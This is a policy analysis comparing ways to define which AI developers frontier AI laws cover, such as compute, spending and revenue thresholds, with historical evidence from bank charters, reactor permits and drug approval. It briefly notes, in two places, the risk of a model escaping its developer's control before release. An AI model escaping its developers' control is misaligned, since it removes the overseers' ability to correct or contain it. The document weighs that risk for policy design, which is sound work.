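Entity-based rules apply to companies with some property, such as a large research budget, and can cover everything those companies do with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for them. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they stress that the figure is only an illustration. They say five to ten firms produce frontier systems in the United States, so their approach would start with about as many developers as the 10²⁶ compute threshold does.

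Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but they think it almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. A company-level test would cover OpenAI regardless of which of its models turned out to be dangerous.

Compute is also getting harder to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy. If a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a better design, then trains a smaller model with that design, legislators have to decide whether the first model's compute should count towards the second model's total. States could answer such questions differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

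Some risks don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems or a spy stealing a training method. A rule about the whole company can deal with these risks more easily than a rule about individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a drug that has already left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does next.

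This is a good argument for company-wide duties but a weaker one for a spending trigger. As they acknowledge, a law could impose such duties on any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 partly does this already by requiring risk plans to cover security and internal governance.

They also expect a spending trigger to need changing much less often than a compute threshold. That is true for the drift caused by better chips, but budgets are growing too. A developer that spends $200 million on AI research today would pass $1 billion in about three years if its budget grew 70% a year.

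*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic company-level tests because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, while a test of company size may catch large firms that are only exploring AI. A test of AI spending avoids the second problem. The DeepSeek example is a stronger objection, but it applies equally to compute thresholds, since its V3 model was well below both the European and the American ones. The report therefore also advises against relying on training compute alone.

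The criticism of company-wide revenue is stronger. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill before it passed, cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Hardly any of them train large AI models. SB 53 also requires a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it will cover far fewer companies, and the estimate mainly shows that revenue alone would be a poor test. The commentary also argues, convincingly, that a 10²⁶ FLOP model is no safer when a lean start-up trains it.

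Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. Revenue from AI products also gives a rough idea of how many people depend on them, and so how much disruption a failure could cause. It is a much worse guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or escape its developer's control before release. A revenue test therefore makes more sense for deciding which companies can afford an audit than which pose a catastrophic risk.

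A revenue cutoff can also change how companies behave. *More on SB 53* compares the revenue threshold to French rules that take effect at fifty employees and distort how firms grow. Brookings reports a worry that companies may restructure to keep their revenue below $500 million. Counting affiliates' revenue, as California does, makes this harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts and regulators can already treat nominally separate firms as one, and that evasion would be especially obvious in an industry with so few companies.

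They worry most that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier. They think rules for the leading companies would still be necessary then, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Moonshot is about three months behind the frontier, so such a spread is no longer a distant possibility.

A capability test would address that problem more directly than any of the four measures here. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which could change over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their own models. Testing by the government or an independent evaluator would reduce that incentive, though someone would first have to decide which developers to test.

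### Requiring both conditions, or either

When a law requires two conditions, the number of developers it covers can't be larger than the number that meet the harder one. When either condition is enough, the number covered is

*N*(A or B) = *N*(A) + *N*(B) − *N*(A and B).

The number of companies covered can depend heavily on whether a law requires both a compute test and a financial test or accepts either. With California's figures, requiring both a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue covers about five developers. Accepting either would cover more than 9,000 companies, nearly all of them irrelevant to frontier AI. If the financial test were $1 billion of AI research spending instead, accepting either would add Amazon, Microsoft and perhaps a few others. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has a publicly known model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

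Requiring developers to meet both a compute and a cost threshold also slows growth in the number covered. Under SB 1047, cheaper chips would at first have brought in more developers, but once a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost less than $100 million, only larger budgets would have done so. At the November 2026 price of $205 million, and with compute per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, reaching that point would take a little under three years.

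But if a law applies only to developers that cross two thresholds, a developer can avoid it by staying below either one. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers have this weakness, because a laboratory with almost no revenue stays out of both tiers no matter how much it spends.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover companies that develop models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test could cover a laboratory with no sales. Counting only AI revenue would probably leave out Aramco, but it would also require accountants to decide how much of Google's advertising revenue comes from AI, although Google would qualify on spending anyway. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, unlike the one in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act.

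The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the number of companies covered as small. Of the twelve developers on the mid-2025 list, eight would almost certainly qualify if they still train models of that size: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba would also qualify once they cross 10²⁵ FLOP, if they haven't already. The total of eight to eleven developers is roughly twice the number California's two conditions cover, because the FLOP threshold is ten times lower. Moonshot could have a model above the threshold and still not be covered if its sales and research budget are small enough.

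## Did licensing keep the number of banks small?

Licensing did not keep the number of banks small. Every American bank needs a licence, yet the United States had between 12,000 and 13,000 independent banks from 1960 to 1980. It now has about 4,200. The number fell first because banks merged and then, after 2008, because almost nobody started new ones. Economists disagree about how much regulation contributed to the lack of new banks. Banking is the closest precedent for a licence to operate as an AI developer, because bank regulators license firms, whereas nuclear and drug regulators approve individual reactors and medicines.

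### What a charter requires

A bank's licence is called a charter. Founders can apply for a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, or for a charter from their state. To accept insured deposits, they also need the approval of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. The chartering agency and the FDIC can each refuse. Once the bank opens, a federal agency supervises it for as long as it operates.

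*Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) lists what states require of founders. The median filing fee is only $3,000. Capital, the owners' own money that absorbs losses, matters far more. The median state minimum is $1.5 million, but New Jersey requires $6 million and New York may require over $30 million for a bank in New York City. Founders also submit a business plan, which the FDIC makes them follow for a set period. In 2009 the FDIC extended this period from three years to seven, with higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations throughout. The FDIC returned it to three years in 2016.

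The FDIC also considers whether the managers are fit to run a bank and whether the bank would serve the "convenience and needs" of its community. The second test gives officials some room to turn down a sound applicant in a town with plenty of banks, though no law sets a maximum number of banks.

### Thousands of licensed banks

The table's averages for new banks up to 2024 come from Jones, Myers and Wilkinson's *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (2026), and the later figures for new banks come from BauerFinancial's *De Novo Banks Gain Momentum* (2026). The total for 2005 comes from Janicki and Prescott's *Changes in the size distribution of U.S. banks* (2006). The year-end totals for 2024 and 2025 are FDIC figures from FRED's *Income and Expense* (2026), and the FDIC (2026) reported the most recent total in August.

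| Period | New banks a year | Banks at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2006 | 185 | About 6,500 (in 2005) |
| 2010–2024 | Fewer than 7 | 4,487 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4,336 |
| January–June 2026 | 7 in six months | 4,238 |

The totals are not strictly comparable because the 2005 figure counts independent banks, while the later ones count every insured institution, including savings institutions (521 of the 4,336 at the end of 2025). Counts of new banks also vary with the definition. For 2023, Jones and colleagues count nine and BauerFinancial counts six.

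Regulators chartered about 9,000 new banks between 1960 and 2023, so licensing was not a barrier to entry for most of that time. The number of banks still halved between 1960 and 2005. Janicki and Prescott found no trend over those years in the share of banks that were new, which means the number fell because banks were leaving faster.

The number of banks fell because the law changed. For most of American history, banks could not open branches in other states, and some states didn't allow branches even within their own borders. These rules limited banks' ability to compete for customers in other towns, so thousands of small banks survived. States began to relax the rules in the 1970s, and Congress removed most of the remaining limits on interstate branching in 1994. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) describes how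 stronger banks then bought weaker and smaller ones. By 2000 fewer than 7,000 independent banks remained. The ten largest held 21% of the industry's assets in 1960 and almost 60% in 2005.

Like the United States, Canada licensed its banks, but it had fewer than ten in 1960. Canadian banks had always been free to open branches across the country, so a few large ones could serve every town. Charters were also harder to get in Canada, where a new bank generally needed its own act of Parliament until 1980. Comparing the two countries therefore can't separate the effect of branching from the effect of a stricter licence. Later events suggest that branching mattered more. After Canada made charters easier to get and admitted foreign-owned banks, dozens of new banks opened, yet the six largest still hold about nine tenths of the assets. The United States became more like Canada once it let banks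 branch freely, even though it didn't make its licence stricter.

### The collapse in new charters

Only four new banks opened in the United States from 2011 to 2013. The only one in 2013 was the Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Its organisers reported that the application process was much longer and more intensive than it used to be.

This lack of new banks did more to shrink the industry than bank failures during the financial crisis. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks left the industry at about the same rate after the crisis as before it. When they simulated 2007 to 2013 with a normal number of new banks, the total fell by 269, compared with 836 in reality, so the lack of new banks accounts for about two thirds of the decline.

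Many bankers and politicians blamed the fall in new banks on the rules that followed the financial crisis, above all the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this with data on new banks in about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013. Their model predicts how likely a new bank is to open in a given county and year, based on the county's population and income, interest rates, and the banking laws in force. Interest rates matter because a new bank has no old loans made at higher rates, so its margins follow current rates closely. The model also includes a variable for the years from 2010 on, which represents everything else that changed after the crisis.

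Under the conditions of 2006, the model predicts 136 new banks a year, close to the actual 145. With the weak economy and low interest rates of 2013 but the regulation switch off, it predicts 34, so at least 75% of the fall would have happened without new regulation. But with the healthy economy of 2006 and the switch on, it predicts only nine new banks, a fall of 94%. The two percentages add to more than 100 because either change alone would have deterred many of the same founders.

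Adams and Gramlich can't say how much of the second effect was due to regulation. New rules arrived at the same time as near-zero interest rates and a new wariness about banking, and their model captures all three with a single on/off variable. In principle, regulation alone could have caused anything from none of the fall to more than nine tenths of it. Their best evidence that the rules specific to new banks weren't the cause is that existing banks also stopped expanding into new areas. The FDIC's longer probation can't explain that, because it applied only to new banks.

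McCord and colleagues point out that, taken literally, the model predicts almost no new banks even if the economy and interest margins recover to their 2006 levels. That is roughly what happened. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate above 5% in 2023, yet fewer than ten new banks opened that year. Low interest rates therefore can't have sustained the collapse, though they may have started it. The FDIC's return to a three-year probation in 2016 didn't revive bank formation either.

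Jones and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, think technology is the main reason so few new banks open. Online and mobile banking let a large bank serve a distant town without building a branch there, which leaves much less reason to start a local bank. They modelled the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023, using national figures for the economy, regulation, technology and population. Their measure of technology, business investment in computers and software, had the largest effect. Under 2023 conditions, the model predicts 16 new banks a year.

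Large cuts in regulation and in the capital needed to open a bank would not add many more banks. Jones and colleagues calculate that lowering both by one standard deviation, a typical change over the period, would add 13 more banks a year. In their conclusion they put the gain at five to six, but 13 is consistent with the separate effects they report.

The evidence for technology is weaker than it looks. The model has only 64 yearly observations, and computer investment rose through most of the period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily. Computer investment is also no longer statistically significant when the model includes the share of customers who bank online. The measure of regulation is even cruder, because it counts pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, which covers rules for the whole economy. A rule that deters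 people from founding banks may take up only a few pages.

Banks' financial accounts don't settle the question either. If compliance had become much more expensive, small banks' overheads should have risen relative to their assets after 2008, but they didn't. In a survey by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the median community bank doubled its compliance staff, but only from one person to two. However, these figures come from banks that were already open, so they can't measure any costs that stopped other people from opening one.

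Capital is a more likely obstacle. ICBA's *How to encourage de novo bank formation* says opening a bank takes $25 million to $30 million, up from $7 million to $9 million before the crisis, and that regulators often want more. ICBA is a trade association of community banks and would like lower requirements, but inflation explains only a small part of the increase. The sum is also many times the legal minimum in most states. Officials who review each application can therefore require much more capital for a licence without any change in the law.

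### When regulators became more welcoming

Since 2025 the heads of the agencies have encouraged new banks. Comptroller Jonathan Gould says that for more than a decade regulators had signalled to founders that they "need not apply". The OCC received 40 applications in the 18 months to August 2026, about 27 a year, compared with fewer than four a year from 2011 to 2014 (OCC, 2026). The first full-service national bank in five years has opened. The FDIC now gives qualified applicants a contingent approval within 120 days and then another year to organise the bank (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*).

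A friendlier regulator only partly explains the applications. Many are for national trust bank charters, a narrower kind that suits companies holding digital assets. S&P Global (2025) links nine filings in the second half of 2025 to a new federal law that made this charter a legal route to issuing stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a value tied to the dollar.

Applications for ordinary banks have risen much less. According to American Banker's *Florida de novo group set to exit the starting blocks* (2026), the FDIC received eight applications for deposit insurance in all of 2025 and six in March 2026 alone. By the middle of 2026, S&P Global (2026) counted four new community banks open and six more approved but not yet open. That is an improvement, but still far below the 185 a year of earlier decades. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*,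 reports research suggesting that even sharp deregulation would not restore the old numbers.

The agencies still turn applicants away. In August 2026 the OCC refused a charter to the Dutch online bank Bunq over "significant supervisory and compliance concerns", according to Lucy's *OCC denies Bunq's 'insufficient' charter application* (2026). A month earlier it had returned an application from the digital-asset company Zerohash without a decision, and Zerohash planned to file again. By November the OCC had a backlog, and PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warns that staff shortages and the approaching 2028 election could make later approvals harder. Even when the law doesn't cap the number of licences, the agency's staffing and leadership can limit how many it grants.

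### Staying below $10 billion

Banking law also has size thresholds that work much like the revenue tests for AI developers. Once a bank has $10 billion in assets, the law caps the fees it can charge shops for debit-card payments, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau begins to examine it. A bank with $9.9 billion therefore has a good reason to stop growing. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the threshold slowed their growth after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced it.

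The threshold can hold some banks back, but others respond by merging, because one large acquisition can take a bank far enough past $10 billion to spread the extra costs over a bigger business. The threshold's effect on the total number of banks is probably small either way, since fewer than one in twenty American banks is that large. A bank that stays at $9.9 billion also still counts toward the total, and it has the same charter and most of the same risks.

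### How a licence without a cap affects the total

Far too few new banks now open to replace those that leave. The number of insured institutions fell by 151 in 2025, although four new banks opened. American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending* reports that in the last quarter of the year, 36 banks merged into others, four sold themselves to non-banks, two closed voluntarily and none failed. By September 2026 the total had fallen to 4,205, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026).

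If *E* new banks open each year and a share *x* of existing banks leaves, the number of banks settles at *E*/*x*, where openings equal exits. About 3.5% of banks left in 2025. At that exit rate, the number would settle at about 5,300 if 185 new banks opened each year, as they did from 1960 to 2006. It would settle at about 770 with 27 new banks a year, which assumes that every recent applicant to the OCC opens a bank, and at 200 with seven a year.

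Even with no new banks and 3.5% of existing banks leaving each year, the total would take about 20 years to halve. The exit rate would probably fall as suitable merger partners became scarce, slowing the decline further.

An open licence can therefore greatly reduce the number of firms, even with no legal limit on that number, if it deters newcomers while mergers continue. But it does not remove existing firms, so the starting number matters. The United States still had more than 5,000 banks after three years with almost no new ones. In an industry that starts with five firms, the same lack of newcomers would keep the number at five or below from the first year.

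## Did approving each reactor and each drug keep the number of their makers small?

Product approval kept down the number of firms with a reactor or a drug on the market, but did much less to limit the number trying to make one. Four companies sold standard power reactors in the United States in the 1970s. About twenty were designing reactors for the American market in 2025, though none of the newcomers has a commercial plant running yet. Thousands of companies develop drugs, and most never get one approved. Anyone may found a company to design reactors or look for medicines and needs permission only later, for each product, whereas a bank needs a licence before it can open.

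### What a reactor licence involves

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial power reactors in the United States. On the older of its main routes, a developer applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design and a description of the site. NRC staff review the reactor's safety and environmental effects, and the commissioners then decide. The permit allows only building, so the developer needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. Since 1989 developers have also been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both steps. For this licence, the NRC reviews the applicant's qualifications as well as the design, the site and the plans for running the plant, so approval depends partly on the firm.

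Long Mott, a proposed plant of four small reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, is an example of how long approval can take. Dow's subsidiary applied for a construction permit at the end of March 2025. NRC staff accepted the application for review in May, finished the environmental review a year later and the safety review in October 2026. The permit followed in November, on an 18-month schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Dow has not decided whether to build the plant. If it does, construction could begin later this decade and operation early in the next.

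The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets a standard rate of $337 an hour for applicants and a reduced rate of $154 for those with advanced reactors, which are mostly new and smaller designs. Seven completed reviews of advanced reactors averaged about 16 months, 18,000 staff hours and $6.6 million, according to the NRC's *Advanced Reactor Landscape Commission Meeting* (2026). At the reduced rate, 18,000 hours would cost about $2.8 million. The owner of a running reactor also pays the NRC about $5.6 million a year.

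These fees are tiny compared with the price of a large plant. The last two big reactors that an American utility completed, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion together. But preparing an application can cost far more than the review. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of work on its first design application. Some of that money paid for engineering that any reactor needs. Still, a start-up has to raise the money years before its first sale, while an established manufacturer can use income from its other business.

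### Reactor makers and plant owners since the 1970s

In the 1970s American utilities could buy a light-water reactor, the standard type cooled by ordinary water, from Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox or Combustion Engineering. Utilities ordered about 250 reactors between the 1950s and 1978, then none until 2008. Orders peaked in 1973, and the utilities eventually cancelled nearly half of the 250, including every reactor ordered after that year.

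With almost no reactor sales at home, two of the four vendors left the business. Combustion Engineering's nuclear division eventually became part of Westinghouse, and the French company Framatome took over Babcock & Wilcox's. Both vendors had already had their designs licensed many times, so licensing can't have directly driven them out.

The number of companies designing reactors is now much larger. In September 2025 the NRC's *Pre-Application Activities for Advanced Reactors* listed 33 projects whose backers were talking to the agency before applying. About 21 companies with their own designs remain after removing duplicates, universities, and utilities that would buy someone else's reactor. These include Westinghouse and General Electric's nuclear business, but most of the others are start-ups.

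The number of companies that own American nuclear plants has fallen, mainly through sales and mergers. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counted 101 utilities with at least a minority stake in an American reactor in 1991 and 87 in 1999. Davis and Wolfram (2012) write in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most owners once had only one or two reactors. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and utilities then sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. By the time Davis and Wolfram wrote, three companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity.

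A buyer needs the NRC's consent to take over a reactor's licence, but this requirement has not stopped consolidation. In March 2026, the agency approved a transfer that will leave NextEra as the only owner of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. As with American banks, the number of owners fell after a change in economic regulation let strong firms buy weaker ones, while safety licensing changed little.

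### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

Slower growth in electricity demand best fits the timing of the collapse in reactor orders. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every decade. After the oil shock of 1973, growth dropped to less than half that rate, and utilities found that they had ordered far more plants than they needed. The accident at Three Mile Island, which led to much stricter safety rules, happened in 1979, after new orders had stopped, and electricity deregulation came later still.

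Rising construction costs then led utilities to cancel many of the reactors already on order. Safety regulation caused part of that rise, because the rules kept changing during construction and builders had to redo work. High interest rates made every delay expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. It attributes the growing cost of containment buildings, which keep radioactive material in after an accident, only partly to safety rules. The results don't isolate licensing's share of the increase, because stricter rules also create more work for supervisors.

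Some reactors are licensed but not built. The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists five companies with combined licences for eight new reactors, of which only the two at Vogtle exist. DTE Electric has had permission to build one in Michigan since 2015, and Duke Energy has had permission to build two in South Carolina since 2016. Cheap natural gas made these projects unattractive, and Vogtle cost more than twice its original budget. The NRC certified NuScale's first design in January 2023, but a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states cancelled the first project that November, after the expected price of its power had risen by about half.

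These cases are good evidence that approval alone isn't enough to keep the number of makers small. They are weaker evidence that approval doesn't matter, because the rules a reactor must satisfy are one reason it costs so much. Licensing probably contributed to the decline in the number of reactor vendors, but less than weak demand and construction costs did. France built one of the world's largest reactor fleets with a single main vendor and a single utility because the government organised the industry that way, so a count of makers alone doesn't show the effect of licensing.

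### Easier licensing since 2024

The United States has recently made reactor licensing faster and cheaper, which offers a rough test of how much licensing kept developers out. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 introduced the reduced hourly rate. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 called for final decisions within 12 or 18 months and fixed caps on fees. A third licensing route, meant to suit any reactor technology, opened in April 2026.

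Reviews did get faster. *US Nuclear Energy Project Tracker Update April 2026* (Richards, 2026) reports that TerraPower, a company Bill Gates co-founded, received a construction permit for its Wyoming reactor in March 2026, after 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, got its permit in September. The NRC (2026) counts the Long Mott permit as the third for an advanced reactor that year.

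The number of new applicants has risen less sharply. The table covers new projects from the signing of the ADVANCE Act to the end of June 2026 and draws on the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026).

| Filed | Applicant | Project | Reactor designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dow | Four reactors in Texas | X-energy |
| April–May 2025 | TVA | One reactor in Tennessee | GE Vernova Hitachi |
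| June 2025 | Fermi America | Four reactors in Texas; application still incomplete | Westinghouse |
| December 2025 | Duke Energy | A site in North Carolina | Not yet chosen |
| December 2025 | Palisades SMR | Early works for two reactors in Michigan | Holtec |
| March 2026 | University of Illinois | A research reactor | NANO Nuclear |
| May 2026 | Eden Radioisotopes | A reactor for making medical isotopes | Not named |

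Developers are applying more often than before. In the three years to mid-2024, they filed four construction-permit applications for advanced reactors, about 1.3 a year. The table shows seven projects over two years, and five of them involve a construction permit, counting the first part of the Michigan application. That is 2.5 a year. But Dow and TVA had been planning their projects long before the rules changed. Of the five applicants that filed after the 2025 order, only Fermi America and Palisades SMR proposed a specific reactor for selling power.

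The NRC expects over 20 applications in the next two years, though that does not mean 20 new firms. *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists five planned applications for one Texas A&M University campus, four of them for reactors from different start-ups. The agency may struggle to keep up with the work, since it hired 72 people and lost 357 between October 2025 and June 2026.

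Most of today's reactor designers started before licensing got easier. About two months after the 2025 order, Exchange Monitor's *Aspiring developers of advanced reactors line up to seek NRC approval* already reported 32 projects in early talks with the agency, only one fewer than in September. A decade earlier, the Washington think tank Third Way had counted nearly 50 North American companies working on advanced nuclear technology. The old licensing rules evidently didn't deter people from founding such companies, but the companies had much more trouble turning a design into a working reactor.

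A separate Department of Energy programme offers stronger evidence that licensing had slowed them down. Under another order from May 2025, the department can authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. Four of these reactors achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026, one more than the programme's target, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). All four belong to young companies: Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo. Aalo's reactor went from groundbreaking to a chain reaction in under eight months.

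These are small test reactors, and Aalo's produced essentially no power. Running one briefly at a government laboratory is much easier than running a commercial plant for 60 years. The companies also had official help and a political deadline. The NRC has proposed a fast route for designs that the department has already tested. If that route works, some of the four companies may become real competitors to Westinghouse.

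The effect of easier licensing on recent activity is hard to separate from that of demand, which recovered at the same time. Aalo, for instance, is designing its plants for AI data centres. Federal subsidies also support several of the leading projects, including Dow's. Two developers, Kairos and TerraPower, had started nuclear construction by May 2026, according to Richards's *US Nuclear Energy Project Tracker Update May 2026* (2026). Both had applied for their permits before the ADVANCE Act became law.

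### How a drug gets approved

American drug approval grew out of two disasters. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent after testing it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had 60 days to refuse a drug. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required companies to show in clinical trials that a drug works.

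A drug company today starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then tells the FDA that it plans to test the drug on people, and it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose in roughly 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 usually involves hundreds or thousands of patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA then takes about a year to review the results, or about eight months for priority drugs. About one in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

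The application fee is more than $4 million, and the FDA can waive it for a small company's first application. As with reactors, producing the evidence costs much more than having officials read it. Estimates of the full cost per approved drug vary widely:

| Estimate | Cost per approved drug | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues (2024) | $173 million in direct spending; $879 million with failures and the cost of capital | Public and commercial data on trials, 2000–2018 |
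| Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) | Median $985 million, mean $1.3 billion | Public accounts for 63 drugs |
| DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) | $2.6 billion | Confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers include. The estimates add the cost of abandoned drugs to the cost of approved ones, because a company must pay for its failures out of its successes. DiMasi and colleagues also account for the years investors wait for their money, using a cost of capital of 10.5% a year. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. Nearly half of their $2.6 billion estimate is this cost of capital. Their sample also leans towards large companies, while the public accounts that Wouters and colleagues used come mostly from smaller ones.

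### The 1962 amendments and smaller firms

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. A model he fitted to the earlier years predicted no such fall, so he attributed nearly all of it to the new law. He concluded that consumers lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

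The amendments probably caused only part of the decline in new drugs. New drugs were already becoming scarcer around 1960, and thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which tightened its rules later and less severely. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much in the United States as in Britain, American regulation roughly halved it, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

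Peltzman mainly counted drugs, not the firms that made them. In other work from the 1970s, Grabowski and Vernon found that the number of firms introducing at least one new drug in the United States fell from about 50 between 1957 and 1961 to fewer than 25 between 1967 and 1971. Some of that fall came from the drop in new drugs, because 16 a year can't come from as many firms as 40 can.

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990), a study of American drug companies from 1960 to 1980, provides the clearest case in any of the three industries of an approval rule favouring large firms over small ones. Tighter FDA regulation severely reduced the research productivity of smaller firms, while the largest suffered only moderately. The largest firms gained overall, because they faced less competition from smaller ones and their higher sales more than made up for the research they lost. A large firm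 could spread the cost of trials and specialist staff over many drugs, and it gained experience with each application.

### How thousands of small drug companies survive

Munos (2009), in *Lessons from 60 Years of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that 261 organisations had won approval for a new drug in the United States since 1950, about 6% of the at least 4,300 companies that had worked on new drugs. Of the 261, 21 produced half of all the new drugs. By the time Munos wrote, 137 of the 261 had disappeared in mergers and 19 had gone out of business, which left 105.

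The 6% figure overstates how strictly approval filters companies. Many of the 4,300 companies were young and still had drugs in trials. Others had sold a promising drug to a larger company, which won the approval and got the credit in Munos's count. Most drugs also fail because they don't work or are too toxic, problems they would have even without an FDA.

Small companies now do much of the drug industry's research. *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Congressional Budget Office, 2021) reported that companies with annual revenue below $500 million had more than 70% of the drugs in phase 3 trials. Companies with revenue below $100 million had developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. Citeline, which sells data on the industry, counted about 5,500 companies with a drug in development in 2023.

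Small drug companies can survive because they don't have to bring a drug to market themselves. A small company typically raises money from investors, takes one or two drugs through early trials and then looks for a large partner to pay for the expensive late trials and deal with the FDA. The partner gets the right to sell the drug, and the small company receives a payment at each stage and a share of later sales. Genentech did this with the first genetically engineered human insulin, which Eli Lilly brought to market in 1982. Genentech was then six years old and had no approved drug of its own. Other small companies sell themselves outright instead of finding a partner.

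Patents make these deals possible by letting a small company show its drug to a partner without losing control of it. But some of them reduce competition. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimates that in 5% to 7% of drug-company takeovers, the buyer wanted to stop development of a drug that would have competed with its own. In general, expensive approval has pushed small firms towards inventing drugs and large ones towards testing and selling them. The number of companies selling a major drug has stayed modest, though far more laboratories now work on new ones.

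### Banks, reactors and drugs compared

| | Banking | Nuclear power | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Each firm | Each reactor and its site | Each drug |
| Cost relative to firm size | $25–30 million in capital, which the owners keep; a lot for founders, trivial for a large bank | About $6.6 million per review, and perhaps hundreds of millions to prepare a new design; little for a utility, a lot for a start-up | Roughly $0.9–2.6 billion per approval, including failures; more than most small firms can raise alone |
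| Legal cap on numbers | None | None | None |
| What happened to the count | From over 12,000 to about 4,200 | Light-water vendors fell from four to two, then about 20 companies designed new reactors; owners merged | Fewer firms introduced drugs after 1962, but thousands now develop them |
| Did licensing cause it? | Not the mergers; economists disagree about the lack of new banks since 2008 | In part, but probably less than weak demand and building costs | Probably much of the harm to smaller firms after 1962 |

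The drug evidence is the strongest of the three because it includes a sudden change in the law and a foreign comparison. Even in that case, the permanent effect was on who could bring a product to market, and small firms found a way around it.

AI shares some of these features. A large training run has a high fixed cost, which favours big companies, and requiring approval for each model resembles drug approval more than a bank charter. A small AI developer can also sell itself to a larger one or work for it, much as biotechnology companies do, and as Inflection more or less did with Microsoft. If approval became expensive, more start-ups might develop new training methods and leave the largest runs to a few partners. The number of developers above the threshold would then stay small, but many people would still know how to build a powerful model.

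Reactor permits are a better precedent than drug approval for limiting the number of developers able to build a dangerous AI model, because a reactor developer needs the permit before construction. A drug company can invent and store a compound without approval, and a stored compound usually harms nobody. A finished AI model, however, could be dangerous before release if someone steals it or it escapes its developer's control. Requiring approval only before release, as with drugs, would therefore do little to limit how many developers can build a dangerous model.

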